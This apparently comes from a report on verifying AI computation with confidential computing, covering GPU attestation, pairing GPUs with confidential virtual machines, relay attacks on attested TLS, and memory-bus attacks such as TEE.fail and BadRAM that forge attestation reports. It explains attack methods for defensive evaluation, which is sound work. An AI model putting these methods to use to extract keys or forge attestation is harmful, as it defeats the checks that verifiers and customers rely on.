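On cards with GDDR6 memory, the verifier should also ask whether ECC was on and how many errors it counted. GPUThor recommends monitoring these counts. Memory develops faults without any attack, so a single uncorrectable error is weak evidence of one, but eleven in a day, each followed by a reset, would need an explanation. GPUBreach's attack on the host also left the GPU needing a reset, so the verifier should ask for the record of resets even when ECC was off. Because Nvidia doesn't explain most of the measurements in the GPU's report, a verifier cannot use that report to confirm the ECC setting. The setting and the counts have to come from software that the verifier has some other reason to trust, such as a program inside a measured virtual machine.

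Finally, the verifier should find out who could run code on the GPU. GPUThor advises against sharing a GPU between customers and recommends restricting untrusted CUDA programs. A commercial customer can follow this advice by renting a whole GPU. This helps less when the operator is under suspicion, because an operator with exclusive use of a GPU can run any attack code on it. In that case, the verifier needs evidence that one measured virtual machine held the GPU for the whole job and that its software accepted no GPU code from outside.

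## Tying the GPU to a confidential virtual machine on the host

A GPU's attestation report doesn't cover the driver that configures the GPU, so an operator can pair a genuine GPU with a modified driver and still get a report that passes verification. Nvidia addresses this by running the driver inside a confidential virtual machine, where the host cannot access it and the CPU can measure it.

### Why the GPU needs an enclave on the host

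The driver copies programs and data from host memory to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a server's CPU and its add-in cards. Without an enclave, anyone who controls the host's operating system can read or change them in transit. Encrypting the connection wouldn't help if the driver ran on the untrusted host, because the driver holds the keys. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) warns that a compromised driver could tamper with the encryption or with the setup of the encrypted session.

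This is why Nvidia's confidential mode requires a confidential virtual machine. Nertney and Mandakolathur recommend SEV-SNP over plain SEV on AMD CPUs because SEV-SNP also protects the integrity of the virtual machine's memory.

The CPU blocks all outside devices, including the GPU, from the virtual machine's private memory. The driver and the GPU therefore exchange data through a *staging buffer* (Nvidia calls it a bounce buffer), an area of ordinary host memory that both can reach. The driver encrypts data before putting it there. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it inside its own protected memory, and results return the same way. The host can access the buffer but can't decrypt the data because it doesn't have the keys.

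### The pairing step by step

Gu and colleagues reconstructed most of this sequence on an H100:

1. The hypervisor assigns a GPU in confidential mode to a new confidential virtual machine. The CPU measures the virtual machine's initial contents and starts it. On Intel hosts, four further registers record components that load later.
2. The driver inside the virtual machine starts the GPU System Processor (GSP). The driver and the GSP agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it.
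3. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most of its control registers, the small storage locations that hold its settings and status.
4. Software in the virtual machine obtains and checks the GPU's report. An outside verifier needs to check this report too, along with the virtual machine's own report.
5. A user or management program marks the GPU as ready, and the driver starts accepting work.

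On an H100, step 2 produces 44 session keys. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect data and commands sent to the security processor SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight copy engines, which move data in and out of the GPU's protected memory. Each copy engine has four keys, one for each direction of the driver's transfers and one for each direction of user programs' transfers.

The copy engines also use counters to detect old messages. If the host resends message 41 when message 42 is due, decryption fails, even though message 41 was genuine when first sent.

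### The case for the pairing

Pairing the GPU with a confidential virtual machine prevents most of the attacks a dishonest administrator could carry out on an ordinary GPU server. The administrator would now have to break an enclave, or find a flaw in the software inside it, to read a customer's prompts from host memory, swap a kernel on its way to the GPU, or use the host's own tools to inspect the model in GPU memory.

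The larger benefit for a verifier is that the virtual machine's image can include the driver as well as the serving software. If the boot chain measures the whole file system, a modified driver changes a value that the CPU signs. The verifier then has evidence about the driver that doesn't come from the driver itself.

The evidence is useful only if an outsider can work out what the measurements should be. CENSUS tried this on Google Cloud with an Ubuntu image and predicted the value of one boot register exactly. A Google tool reproduced the measurement of the virtual machine's firmware, although some of the firmware's source code is not public. CENSUS found no way to rebuild the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines, so a verifier had to accept Intel's value for that measurement.

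Pairing the GPU with a confidential virtual machine moves some problems from the GPU to the host. An attacker who takes over the virtual machine after launch controls a driver that the GPU trusts, but neither device's measurements change.

### What the host can still see and change

To test how well an H100 shuts out the host, Gu and colleagues read the main window through which the host reaches the GPU's registers, 4 bytes at a time. This took about 4.2 million reads in each mode:

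| Result of the read | Ordinary mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | about 12% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The figure of 99.78% slightly overstates the firewall's effect, because most of these addresses returned only errors in ordinary mode. The number of fields that returned a value is a better measure, and it fell by more than 99%, from about 333,000 to 1,042. Nvidia keeps some registers open for managing the GPU but doesn't document what each one does, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain why each is necessary. Their program only read the registers, so the test doesn't show whether the host can also write to the 1,042 fields that remain visible.

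The researchers then examined the queues through which the driver and the GSP exchange commands. The contents of the commands were encrypted, but the information for managing the queues was not. The host could read where each message was, how many queue slots it took up, and which message came next, and it could change some of these values.

Suppose the driver has placed commands in slots 5, 6 and 7, and a pointer marks slot 5 as the next for the GSP to read. If the host changes the pointer to 6, the GSP might skip the command in slot 5. If the host later moves the pointer back, the GSP might run a command twice. The host cannot write its own commands because it doesn't have the key. Gu and colleagues infer from the layout of the queues that an attacker could reorder, repeat or omit commands. They do not report a working attack, so it is unclear how much harm an operator could do this way.

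They also found smaller leaks. When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends signed commands to SEC2 to wipe that memory. The host cannot alter those commands, but it can tamper with the signal that the wipe has finished. The host can also estimate the size of some transfers from how long they take, because 4,096-byte transfers were noticeably slower than those of 256 bytes or less.

The path that carries GPU kernels and their launch settings matters most to a verifier who wants to know which program ran. Gu and colleagues could not determine how well confidential mode protects this path, because NVIDIA's CUDA software is closed-source. They did see the software fetching session keys and calling encryption functions. This is consistent with NVIDIA's account that the driver signs and encrypts both commands and data, but it does not independently confirm that every field is protected.

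Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's security team, and their paper includes no reply from the company. They recommend encrypting the queue information along with the commands.

### Two valid reports from different machines

Suppose an operator has three servers. Server A runs an approved confidential virtual machine, server B contains a genuine H100 in confidential mode, and server C runs the actual workload without protection. The verifier sends the nonce 7391, and the operator returns reports from A's CPU and B's GPU, both containing 7391. Every signature and measurement is correct, but neither report contains any evidence about server C.

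The nonce shows that both devices signed their reports after the verifier chose it, but not that they are in the same machine or share session keys. In TEE.fail, an attack on the host's memory, researchers reused a GPU report from another machine. The GPU report that Gu and colleagues describe doesn't identify a virtual machine or a session, so something else has to link the GPU to the virtual machine.

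One option is to build a chain of challenges. CENSUS did this on Google Cloud:

1. The client sends a nonce to the virtual machine, which creates a new key pair and a certificate containing the nonce.
2. The virtual machine requests a report from the CPU. It fills the report's 64-byte free field with the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks this report and opens an encrypted connection, accepting only the same certificate.
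4. Over that connection, the virtual machine has its GPU attested and returns a signed result.

The certificate links the connection to the virtual machine, and the client relies on the virtual machine's measured software to verify the GPU. In this prototype the virtual machine also chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client relies on the same software to ensure that the GPU's report is new. A stricter verifier could require the GPU's nonce to be a hash of the verifier's own nonce and the certificate, which would make the GPU's report valid for that exchange only.

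The virtual machine has to check that the GPU that signed the attestation report is the same one it shares session keys with. Otherwise, something between them could forward the report request to a genuine GPU elsewhere. Gu and colleagues describe the key agreement and the report check as separate stages and do not describe a check that connects them. A verifier should ask Nvidia how its software connects them.

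A composite report combines the evidence about the virtual machine and the GPU in one signed result. Intel's verification service offers such a report, but it didn't work on Google Cloud when CENSUS tested it in April 2025, so CENSUS built its own chain. A composite report is easier to handle than two separate ones, but signing them together doesn't show that the GPU is tied to that virtual machine. The service that combines them has to check the link itself or rely on measured software that does.

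The third approach uses hardware support for the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a standard for bringing PCIe devices inside an enclave's protection. A trusted component on the CPU's side authenticates the GPU and passes the GPU's evidence to the virtual machine, which decides whether to accept the GPU. A companion standard encrypts the PCIe link. Once the virtual machine accepts the GPU, the CPU lets that GPU read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly.

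| Method | What links the virtual machine to the GPU | What the verifier still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Same nonce in two reports | Nothing | The operator's word that the devices are together |
| Chain of challenges | Measured software in the virtual machine | That nobody has hijacked the software, and that it identifies its own GPU correctly |
| Composite report | The service or software that combines the evidence | That it checked the link as well as the two signatures |
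| TDISP | The CPU and the encrypted link | The CPU's protections, and the virtual machine's statement of which GPU it accepted |

TDISP should also reduce the leaks from the command queues, because the hardware encrypts everything on the link and data no longer has to wait in memory that the host can read. With staging buffers, Nvidia's programmers have to decide which data to encrypt, and Gu and colleagues point out that the programmers can miss some.

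### Relays between the verifier and the virtual machine

The verifier's own connection to the virtual machine has a similar weakness. Most secure internet connections use TLS, a protocol in which the two sides first agree on encryption keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report, so that the client knows what software is at the other end. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid identity and a valid report are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

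In a relay attack, the client connects to the attacker's machine, which passes the client's challenge to a genuine enclave and returns the enclave's report as its own. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) analyzed seven ways to tie the report to the connection during the handshake. Using ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, they found that all seven allow relays. Van Lare (2026) argues in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* that this happens because the enclave produces its report before the key that will encrypt the client's data exists, so the report cannot refer to that key. Van Lare's company sells an alternative, but Sardar and colleagues also recommend attesting after the handshake.

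How easy the attack is depends on what the report covers. If it covers only a nonce, the attacker can forward the nonce, as Sardar (2026) illustrates. If it covers the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. The vulnerability record *CVE-2026-33697*, for the confidential AI system Cocos AI, describes an attacker who extracts that key from the enclave's side of the connection.

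This condition explains an apparent disagreement. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes designs that put the server's certificate in the report as robust, while Sardar and colleagues count designs that rely on the server's public key among the seven that fail. Such a design stops only attackers who don't have the private key. A remote intruder would need a bug or a badly generated key to get it. An operator that wrote the enclave's software might have built in a way to export the key, so a verifier reading the source code should look for one. The CENSUS prototype depends on the same kind of secret.

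The safer design produces the report after the handshake and ties it to a secret that only the two ends of the finished connection share. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, switched to attestation after the handshake in September 2026. In a draft from that month, Sardar and colleagues still considered Edgeless Systems' Contrast and a Meta AI system vulnerable. *TEE Anchor* proposes a different defense, in which a trustworthy organization certifies the machine as its own. That could reassure a cloud customer, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects the organization.

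None of these attacks breaks the CPU's enclave or forges a report. They make a genuine report appear to describe the wrong machine.

### What operators can deploy now

The deployed systems these sources describe still use staging buffers. NVIDIA's release notes for the 580 driver series (2025) list support for one GPU per confidential virtual machine on Hopper and Blackwell, with staging buffers on both. A separate Hopper mode gives eight GPUs to one virtual machine but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted.

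TDISP needs support in the CPU, the GPU, any PCIe switch between them, and the software. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it as a way to connect Blackwell GPUs, but Gu and colleagues report that, according to Nvidia's notes, the later 590 driver still offered only staging buffers. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026. In May, *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) reported that TDISP had not yet reached mainstream software. A month later, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found the driver still using staging buffers on a B200.

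A verifier should therefore assume that an installed system uses staging buffers unless the operator can show otherwise. A GPU model's support for TDISP isn't evidence that a particular server uses it.

### Whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory

Confidential mode could protect the GPU's memory by encrypting its contents, so that someone who tapped the memory chips would see only scrambled data, or by leaving the contents readable and blocking outside access. The two 2026 performance studies disagree about which method Blackwell uses. Asad and Grunseid describe data in GPU memory as encrypted, but they did not test security properties. Yin and Wang write that the memory is "firewalled, not encrypted," but they cite Gu and colleagues, who tested the earlier H100.

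Nvidia states in its release notes that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory. It does not state this in the entry for the B200. The difference is consistent with where the memory is located. The RTX card's memory chips are outside the GPU's package, where someone could attach a probe. The B200's high-bandwidth memory is inside the package, and Nvidia's threat model excludes attackers who open the package.

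The documents therefore support a claim of memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000, but not for the B200 or its successor, the B300. Until Nvidia states otherwise, a verifier should assume that those two GPUs only restrict access to their memory and don't encrypt it. Yin and Wang's memory test ran about 9% slower on a B300 in confidential mode, but that slowdown neither proves nor rules out encryption.

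### The performance cost

Yin and Wang found that confidential mode reduced the throughput of language models on a B300 by 13–27%. The GPU still multiplied matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. The slowdown came from moving data between the virtual machine and the GPU, where a single program's copying speed fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Sending data in many small transfers was especially slow because each transfer takes a fixed time to set up. For one model, changing a single scheduling option recovered 57% of the lost throughput.

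The performance loss depends heavily on the software. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 1–3% on B200s with well-configured software, but 30–40% with some standard configurations. Training on eight B200s was 10–13% slower, which they attribute to encrypting the traffic between the GPUs.

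## Weighing memory-bus attacks on the host processor

When a GPU works with a confidential virtual machine, the verifier depends on the report that the host's CPU signs. In 2024 and 2025, researchers published four attacks that undermine the CPU's protections. Each attack requires physical access to the server's memory, and the equipment costs between about $10 and $1,000. One attack let the researchers present an unprotected GPU workload as a protected one, although none of the four breaks the GPU itself.

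### How server enclaves encrypt memory

A server's main memory sits in modules that plug into the motherboard. The CPU works on unencrypted data internally and encrypts an enclave's data before sending it to a module over the wires of the memory bus. Someone who taps those wires sees only ciphertext.

On current server CPUs, the ciphertext depends on three things:

ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, data)

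The CPU keeps the key secret. Because the address is an input, the same data looks different at two addresses. But nothing in the formula changes between one write and the next, so the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same. Encryption with this property is *deterministic*. SGX, Intel's technology for single-application enclaves, originally avoided it by adding a counter that changed at every write:

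ciphertext = encrypt(key, address, counter, data)

Suppose an enclave keeps a "yes" or a "no" at one address and updates it five times. With made-up ciphertexts, an observer on the memory bus would see something like this:

| Update | Data | Ciphertext without a counter | Ciphertext with a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 8F | 8F |
| 2 | no | 21 | C4 |
| 3 | yes | 8F | 5A |
| 4 | yes | 8F | 13 |
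| 5 | no | 21 | E7 |

The observer doesn't have the key in either case, but without a counter they can tell that updates 1, 3 and 4 are the same. If they learn some other way that update 1 was a "yes", they can read all five.

The CPU encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, and Intel acknowledges in a 2026 technical paper that an observer who sees many writes can build a dictionary for each block. This works when a block takes only a few values, or when the observer can predict some of them. A block of random data has far too many possible values for this method.

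The counter also prevented *replay*, in which an attacker puts old ciphertext back in memory, because the CPU accepted only data that matched the latest counter. Without a counter, the old ciphertext decrypts correctly and the enclave uses an out-of-date value.

### Why server chips gave up the counters

The counters need protection too, since an attacker who could roll back a counter could also roll back the data. The CPU doesn't have room for all of them, so SGX kept most of them in main memory and protected them with more counters, arranged in a tree whose top level stayed on the chip. The Intel paper *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first appeared in 2021) explains why the company abandoned this design for servers.

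Each level added to the tree covers eight times as much memory. According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel wanted to increase protected memory 2,048-fold, from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Three more levels would cover only 512 times as much (8 × 8 × 8), so the tree would need four. The counters take up memory, and the CPU may have to fetch several of them for each read. Programs that used a lot of SGX memory were already slow for this reason. Confidential virtual machines use many gigabytes of memory, and *Obelix* (2025) gives the same explanation for why both Intel and AMD encrypt it deterministically.

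Intel replaced the tree with lower-overhead defenses against hostile software. One is an extra bit stored with each line of memory that records whether an enclave wrote the line. If other software tries to read an enclave's line, the CPU returns a fixed value instead of the ciphertext. AMD's design let the hypervisor read the ciphertext but not change it. Its Zen 5 server chips added an option to hide the ciphertext from the hypervisor.

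The CPU enforces these rules on software, so they don't restrict a device attached to the memory bus. In their table of protections, Johnson and colleagues mark the new design as offering no defense against hardware attacks on integrity or against replay. They claim confidentiality only against an attacker who sees the ciphertext once, such as someone who pulls out a memory module and reads it.

Intel's 2026 paper rates confidentiality against physical attacks as "partial", and the design still has no protection against replay, even in an optional mode that stores a short integrity code with each line of memory. The CPU computes the code from the ciphertext, the address, the ownership bit and a secret key, but doesn't include a counter, so an attacker who restores an old line together with its old code would pass the check.

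### Observing memory and redirecting it

An *interposer* is a device placed between a memory module and its socket to observe or alter memory traffic. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe the traffic, recording ciphertexts and looking for repeated values, as in the yes-or-no example.

BadRAM and Battering RAM instead make two addresses lead to the same memory cell, a technique called *aliasing*. Suppose an enclave stores data at address 100, and the CPU blocks all other software from that address. If address 900 secretly leads to the same cell, the host can use it to get around the block. The host still can't decrypt the data, but it can save the ciphertext on Monday and put it back on Friday, and the CPU will accept Monday's data as current.

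This kind of replay can corrupt attestation itself. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD's security processor keeps each virtual machine's launch measurement in an encrypted page of main memory, which the hypervisor is not allowed to change. An attacker with an alias for that page could replace its contents. Wilke, one of the BadRAM researchers, describes how aliases restored the host software's ability to write to protected memory and let the team forge SEV-SNP attestation reports.

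Intel's server chips already checked for memory aliases at start-up, and AMD added a similar check after BadRAM. Battering RAM uses an interposer to create the alias later, and *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) notes that this evades a check made only at boot. The attack exploits the same time-of-check to time-of-use gap that affects a GPU's boot measurements, but in the wiring of the host's memory.

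All four attacks are inexpensive. De Meulemeester's slides on *BadRAM* list its cost as about $10, and KU Leuven, the university where the Battering RAM team works, says the team's interposer costs less than 50 euros. The table compares the four attacks. DDR5 is the current generation of server memory, and DDR4 is the previous one.

| | BadRAM | Battering RAM | WireTap | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
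| Method | Aliases present from start-up | Aliases created while the machine runs | Observation | Observation |
| Memory | DDR4 and DDR5 | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | About $10 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 | Under $1,000 |
| Physical access | To a memory module, once | To the motherboard, to fit an interposer | To the motherboard, to fit an interposer | To the motherboard, to fit an interposer |
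| Protections affected | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| What the researchers obtained | Forged AMD attestation reports | Secrets from protected memory | An Intel signing key and forged SGX reports | An Intel signing key, forged SGX and TDX reports, and a program's signing keys on AMD |

The attackers also need control of the host's software, but enclaves are supposed to be safe against someone who has that.

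According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an engineer who builds such systems, the WireTap team extracted an Intel signing key in under 45 minutes. They used this single key to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its users' data private. The network accepted their forged report and sent them the secret from which it derives its encryption keys.

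### TEE.fail

Chuang and colleagues describe TEE.fail as the first attack of this kind on DDR5 memory. Earlier work had put the cost of equipment for observing a memory bus at about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 by buying secondhand parts. They used an interposer, which they built with tweezers and a soldering iron, and an outdated logic analyzer, an instrument that records electrical signals.

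The researchers' interposer could observe only one memory channel, while Intel requires a server that uses TDX to have at least 16. They therefore modified the host's operating system to send the data they wanted through that channel. They also used the modified operating system to control when the enclave ran, so they could match each ciphertext to a step of the program.

The attack targeted the key on which Intel's attestation depends. Each Intel machine has a certification key that Intel vouches for. This key signs an attestation key, which signs reports about enclaves and confidential virtual machines. SGX and TDX rely on the same certification key. An Intel enclave uses this key in main memory, so its data crosses the bus.

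To make a signature, the enclave works through a secret number a few bits at a time, using each piece to pick an entry from a table of values that anyone can compute. If the secret number had four decimal digits, the table would have ten entries, one for each digit. The attacker first learns what each entry looks like when encrypted. If the ciphertexts for entries 3, 1, 3 and 8 then appear in that order, the secret number is 3138. With the actual secret number and the finished signature, the attacker can calculate the private key. Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signing operation.

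The machine the researchers attacked had all of Intel's updates and Intel's best status, "UpToDate," so a verifier that requires the latest firmware would have accepted it. With the certification key, the researchers could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report they liked, on any computer. The engineer's review mentions a forged TDX report that passed at Intel's highest trust level even though its measurements were nonsense.

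According to the review, the attack takes about 15 minutes. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a press report that calls it a three-minute attack. The figures may cover different steps, but either would fit into an ordinary maintenance visit.

The team demonstrated TEE.fail on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon processors. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), also lists the fourth generation and the newer Xeon 6.

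On AMD, the researchers recovered signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server chip. AMD's option to hide ciphertext did not prevent this, because it hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, whereas the interposer reads it from the bus. OpenSSL's code was also written to take the same time whatever the key is, a standard defense against timing attacks, but *Obelix* warns that such code is especially vulnerable to attacks that compare ciphertexts.

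These keys belonged to a program in the virtual machine, not to AMD. AMD's security processor signs attestation reports with a key derived from fuses in the chip. *TEE Anchor* names SGX and TDX as the designs whose attestation keys an attacker can steal this way, because they keep those keys in main memory. TEE.fail therefore led to forged Intel reports but not forged AMD ones.

A stolen program key is still a serious problem for a verifier, because it can enable a relay attack on attested TLS. Memory-bus attacks also expose other secrets in memory. In a separate test on SGX, Chuang and colleagues took a key directly from Secret Network's enclave and used it to obtain the network's master key, without needing Intel's certification key.

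### From a stolen Intel key to a false claim about a GPU

The researchers then used their forged reports against dstack, software from Phala Network that runs containers in TDX virtual machines and can also attest an Nvidia GPU. The attack combined three computers' worth of evidence:

1. The attacker extracts the certification key from a genuine, fully updated Intel machine.
2. The attacker runs the workload on a computer with no enclave.
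3. The attacker writes a report that describes an approved confidential virtual machine and signs it using the stolen key.
4. The attacker obtains a genuine report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presents it as its own.
5. The verifier checks both reports and finds valid signatures and correct measurements.

Chuang and colleagues did this with two applications, one that hosts programming notebooks and one that gives users access to a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while running with no protection.

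Nvidia's part of the evidence was true. A genuine GPU had loaded approved firmware and signed a report about it. Nobody had extracted the GPU's keys or forged its signature. The claim that this GPU was working for an approved virtual machine was false, and it rested on Intel's signature.

| Claim | Could the verifier still rely on it? |
|---|---|
| A genuine Nvidia GPU signed the GPU report | Yes |
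| That GPU loaded approved firmware | Yes |
| The host report came from a genuine confidential virtual machine | No |
| The GPU was attached to that virtual machine | No |
| The approved driver and application ran | No |

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, attributes the borrowing to the lack of a link between Nvidia's reports and a particular virtual machine. Adding that link would stop an attacker who can only borrow reports, but not one who can forge the host's report. Most methods of checking the link rely on measured software, which would not exist if the host's report were forged.

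The attacker might not even need to borrow a report, since a modified driver outside any enclave could in principle set up a session with the attacker's own GPU and request one.

A key like this would be more useful to an AI operator than most software flaws. The operator could submit reports that list the hashes of an approved inference server and an approved model while the machine trained something else. Measuring the container, the start-up command and the weights would not prevent this, because all of those measurements reach the verifier under the CPU's signature.

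### Why chip makers exclude physical attacks

Neither company plans to fix this on existing chips. Intel repeated in its announcement that such attacks are outside the scope of its enclaves' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. SecurityWeek reported that both companies had responded similarly to Battering RAM a month earlier, and the researchers confirmed that no software or firmware update could remove that vulnerability.

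Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually also houses the hardware. SEV-SNP's threat model can therefore look contradictory, because it includes attacks that company makes through the hypervisor but excludes physical tampering with the machine.

There is a sensible argument for treating the two roles differently. One administrator with a stolen password can attack thousands of servers remotely, possibly leaving few traces. Fitting an interposer requires someone to enter the building, open a particular server and come back for the results. In the review, the engineer lists armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centers, and argues that it would be hard to do this without leaving traces or prompting an employee to report it. A cloud company caught attacking its own customers would also lose far more business than it gained.

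A bank that rents servers from a large cloud company can reasonably accept this argument, but it is incomplete. An insider may need only a few minutes with a machine. A government could also order the company to hand over data. According to the review, the US issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, and these can forbid the recipient from telling the customer. The company would more likely comply with such an order by quietly changing the software around the enclave than by having someone open a server.

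Schneier rejects the exclusion altogether, because he considers physical access the threat that enclaves are meant to counter. His objection is too broad for the bank, whose main worry is an intruder or a rogue administrator, but it is fair when the person being checked has physical access to the servers.

### When the operator is under suspicion

An AI operator suspected of breaking a rule employs the guards, so it can fit an interposer during normal maintenance and take as long as it needs. The equipment costs very little compared with an AI server. Reputation is also a weaker deterrent, because the operator is hiding its own work rather than betraying a customer. The main remaining deterrent is that an employee might talk, but the scheme needs only a few people.

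The operator can remove the interposer after obtaining the key, so a later inspection may find nothing.

Intel's certificate ties the extracted key to the machine it came from, so every report forged with it carries that machine's identity. A verifier that expects reports from 100 servers would notice if they all had the same identity. To forge all 100, the operator would have to extract 100 keys, which takes 25 hours at 15 minutes each, plus the time to install the equipment. That is unlikely to stop the operator, who might need only a handful of keys to hide a single project.

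An Intel server can discard its platform keys in a "factory reset" and generate new ones, which gives it a new identity. If an inspector watches the reset and the verifier then accepts only the new identity, a key stolen before the reset no longer works. But the operator could attack the new keys as soon as the inspector leaves.

Requiring AMD hosts would not solve the problem, because *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes a software-only way to extract the root of AMD's attestation key from an older generation of chips.

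### Changing the encryption

The most complete remedy would be to encrypt the same data differently on every write and detect replay. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot add this to existing CPUs by updating their microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor. They therefore expect attacks on the memory bus to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

In *SecScale*, Sunny, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) propose a design for future chips that replaces the single tree of counters with many smaller trees of integrity codes and lets the CPU start using data before the integrity check finishes. They report that the design protects all of memory against replay and runs 10% faster than its nearest competitor. That comparison is with other protected designs, so it doesn't show how much slower chips would run if their makers switched from today's encryption.

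Another option, suggested in De Meulemeester's slides, is to build the memory into the same package as the processor, which leaves no exposed bus to tap. But the owner then can't add memory later, and the package limits how much fits. Data-center GPUs are already built this way, but host CPUs need much more memory, and their owners expect to choose how much.

In the meantime, Intel suggests that programmers mix a random value into sensitive data and change it on every write, so that the same secret no longer produces the same ciphertext. Choosing the random value only once isn't enough, because the attacker can still build a dictionary, though a larger one. The method uses extra memory, and the programmer has to apply it to every value worth protecting. Intel could presumably do this in the enclave that handles its certification key. That alone would fall short, because in their test on Secret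 Network, Chuang and colleagues took the application's own key without going through Intel's enclave.

### Vouching for where a processor is

The other responses leave the encryption as it is and try to show that the processor is somewhere safe. An ordinary attestation report doesn't show where the processor is. The engineer's review gives the example of Google Cloud, which publishes the firmware for its confidential virtual machines. Anyone with a TDX machine at home can run that firmware and get a report that looks the same as one from a Google data center.

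**Lists of approved processors** are the simplest form. Every CPU that supports these enclaves has a unique identifier, which appears in its reports or certificates. The verifier accepts reports only from a list of CPUs known to be in secure places. A key stolen from a secondhand server is then useless, because that server's CPU isn't on the list.

Intel is standardizing a way to create such lists. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular Intel machine belongs to a named owner. Intel has released open-source tools for making and checking these statements. According to the draft, an endorsement is only as trustworthy as its signer, and the verifier decides which signers to trust.

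Endorsements can also become outdated. The draft has no way to revoke a single endorsement, and Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. Suppose a cloud company endorses a server in 2026 and sells it in 2028. Unless someone performs a factory reset, the buyer can present the old endorsement until 2031.

**Proof of Cloud** is the name of both a research design and an alliance. The design, described in *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025), combines a confidential virtual machine's report with one from a TPM, the security chip that records a server's start-up. The cloud company certifies the TPM, so matching the two reports shows that the virtual machine is running on that company's hardware. The researchers built a prototype with Intel TDX on Google Cloud. *Proof of Cloud* treats the data center as a disinterested third party with a reputation to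 protect. That is a reasonable description of Google when its customer is under scrutiny, but if Google were the AI developer under scrutiny, the certificate would come from the company being checked.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance's approach suits a suspicious verifier better. Several independent organizations keep a shared register of processors and their locations, and they add a machine only by majority vote. According to the engineer's review, only the basic level was operating when the review was published. At that level, human witnesses confirm that a machine is under a particular provider's control. Witnessing each CPU is slow, which would be a problem for a data center with thousands of servers.

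A witness also sees the machine on only one day. If the operator fits an interposer a week later, the register still lists the machine as secure. The alliance's plans include a level with continuous monitoring, which would address this, but that level was not yet in use.

With TEE Anchor, published in September 2026, an organization vouches for each of its machines by signing a certificate containing the CPU's identifier. The verifier checks that this identifier matches the one in the attestation evidence. This works for Intel, AMD and Arm enclaves, needs no TPM and adds about 5 milliseconds to a check. The organization can revoke a certificate when it sells a machine. An attacker with a stolen Intel key still cannot pass off another machine as the organization's, because the key's certificate contains the identifier of the machine it came from.

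The paper excludes attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines, and makes the organization responsible for keeping them out.

| Reply | Who vouches for the machine | What that party could get wrong or hide |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Whoever compiles the list, or the signer of an ownership endorsement | A machine on the list may have moved, or its owner may be the attacker |
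| Proof of Cloud, research design | The cloud company that certifies the TPM | The company may attack its own machine |
| Proof of Cloud, alliance | Independent witnesses | Someone may tamper with the machine after the visit |
| TEE Anchor | The organization that runs the machine | The organization may attack its own machine |

Many blockchain networks had relied on attestation to let strangers join. According to the engineer's review, every network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already checked who its operators were or began to do so. These networks still use attestation, but they no longer accept a valid report from just anyone.

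For a verifier checking an AI operator, these tools are useful only if someone other than the operator vouches that the machine has not been tampered with. That party would need custody of the machine, or a reliable way to detect tampering, from when the machine generated its keys until the computation ended. Cloud customers get something close to this because the cloud company, rather than the customer, has custody of the hardware. An AI developer that runs its own data center has no such third party, so an inspector would have to fill that role, using seals, cameras or a permanent presence on site.

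## Weighing software attacks and stolen attestation keys on the host processor

Seals and cameras can show that nobody opened a server, but not that nobody attacked it entirely through software. Confidential virtual machines are meant to withstand such attacks, even from a hostile hypervisor. In 2025 and 2026, researchers repeatedly broke AMD's version without tapping the memory bus and found serious flaws in Intel's. An operator under suspicion already controls the hypervisor and can run a working software attack on a thousand servers almost as easily as on one.

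### How a host failure affects a joint claim

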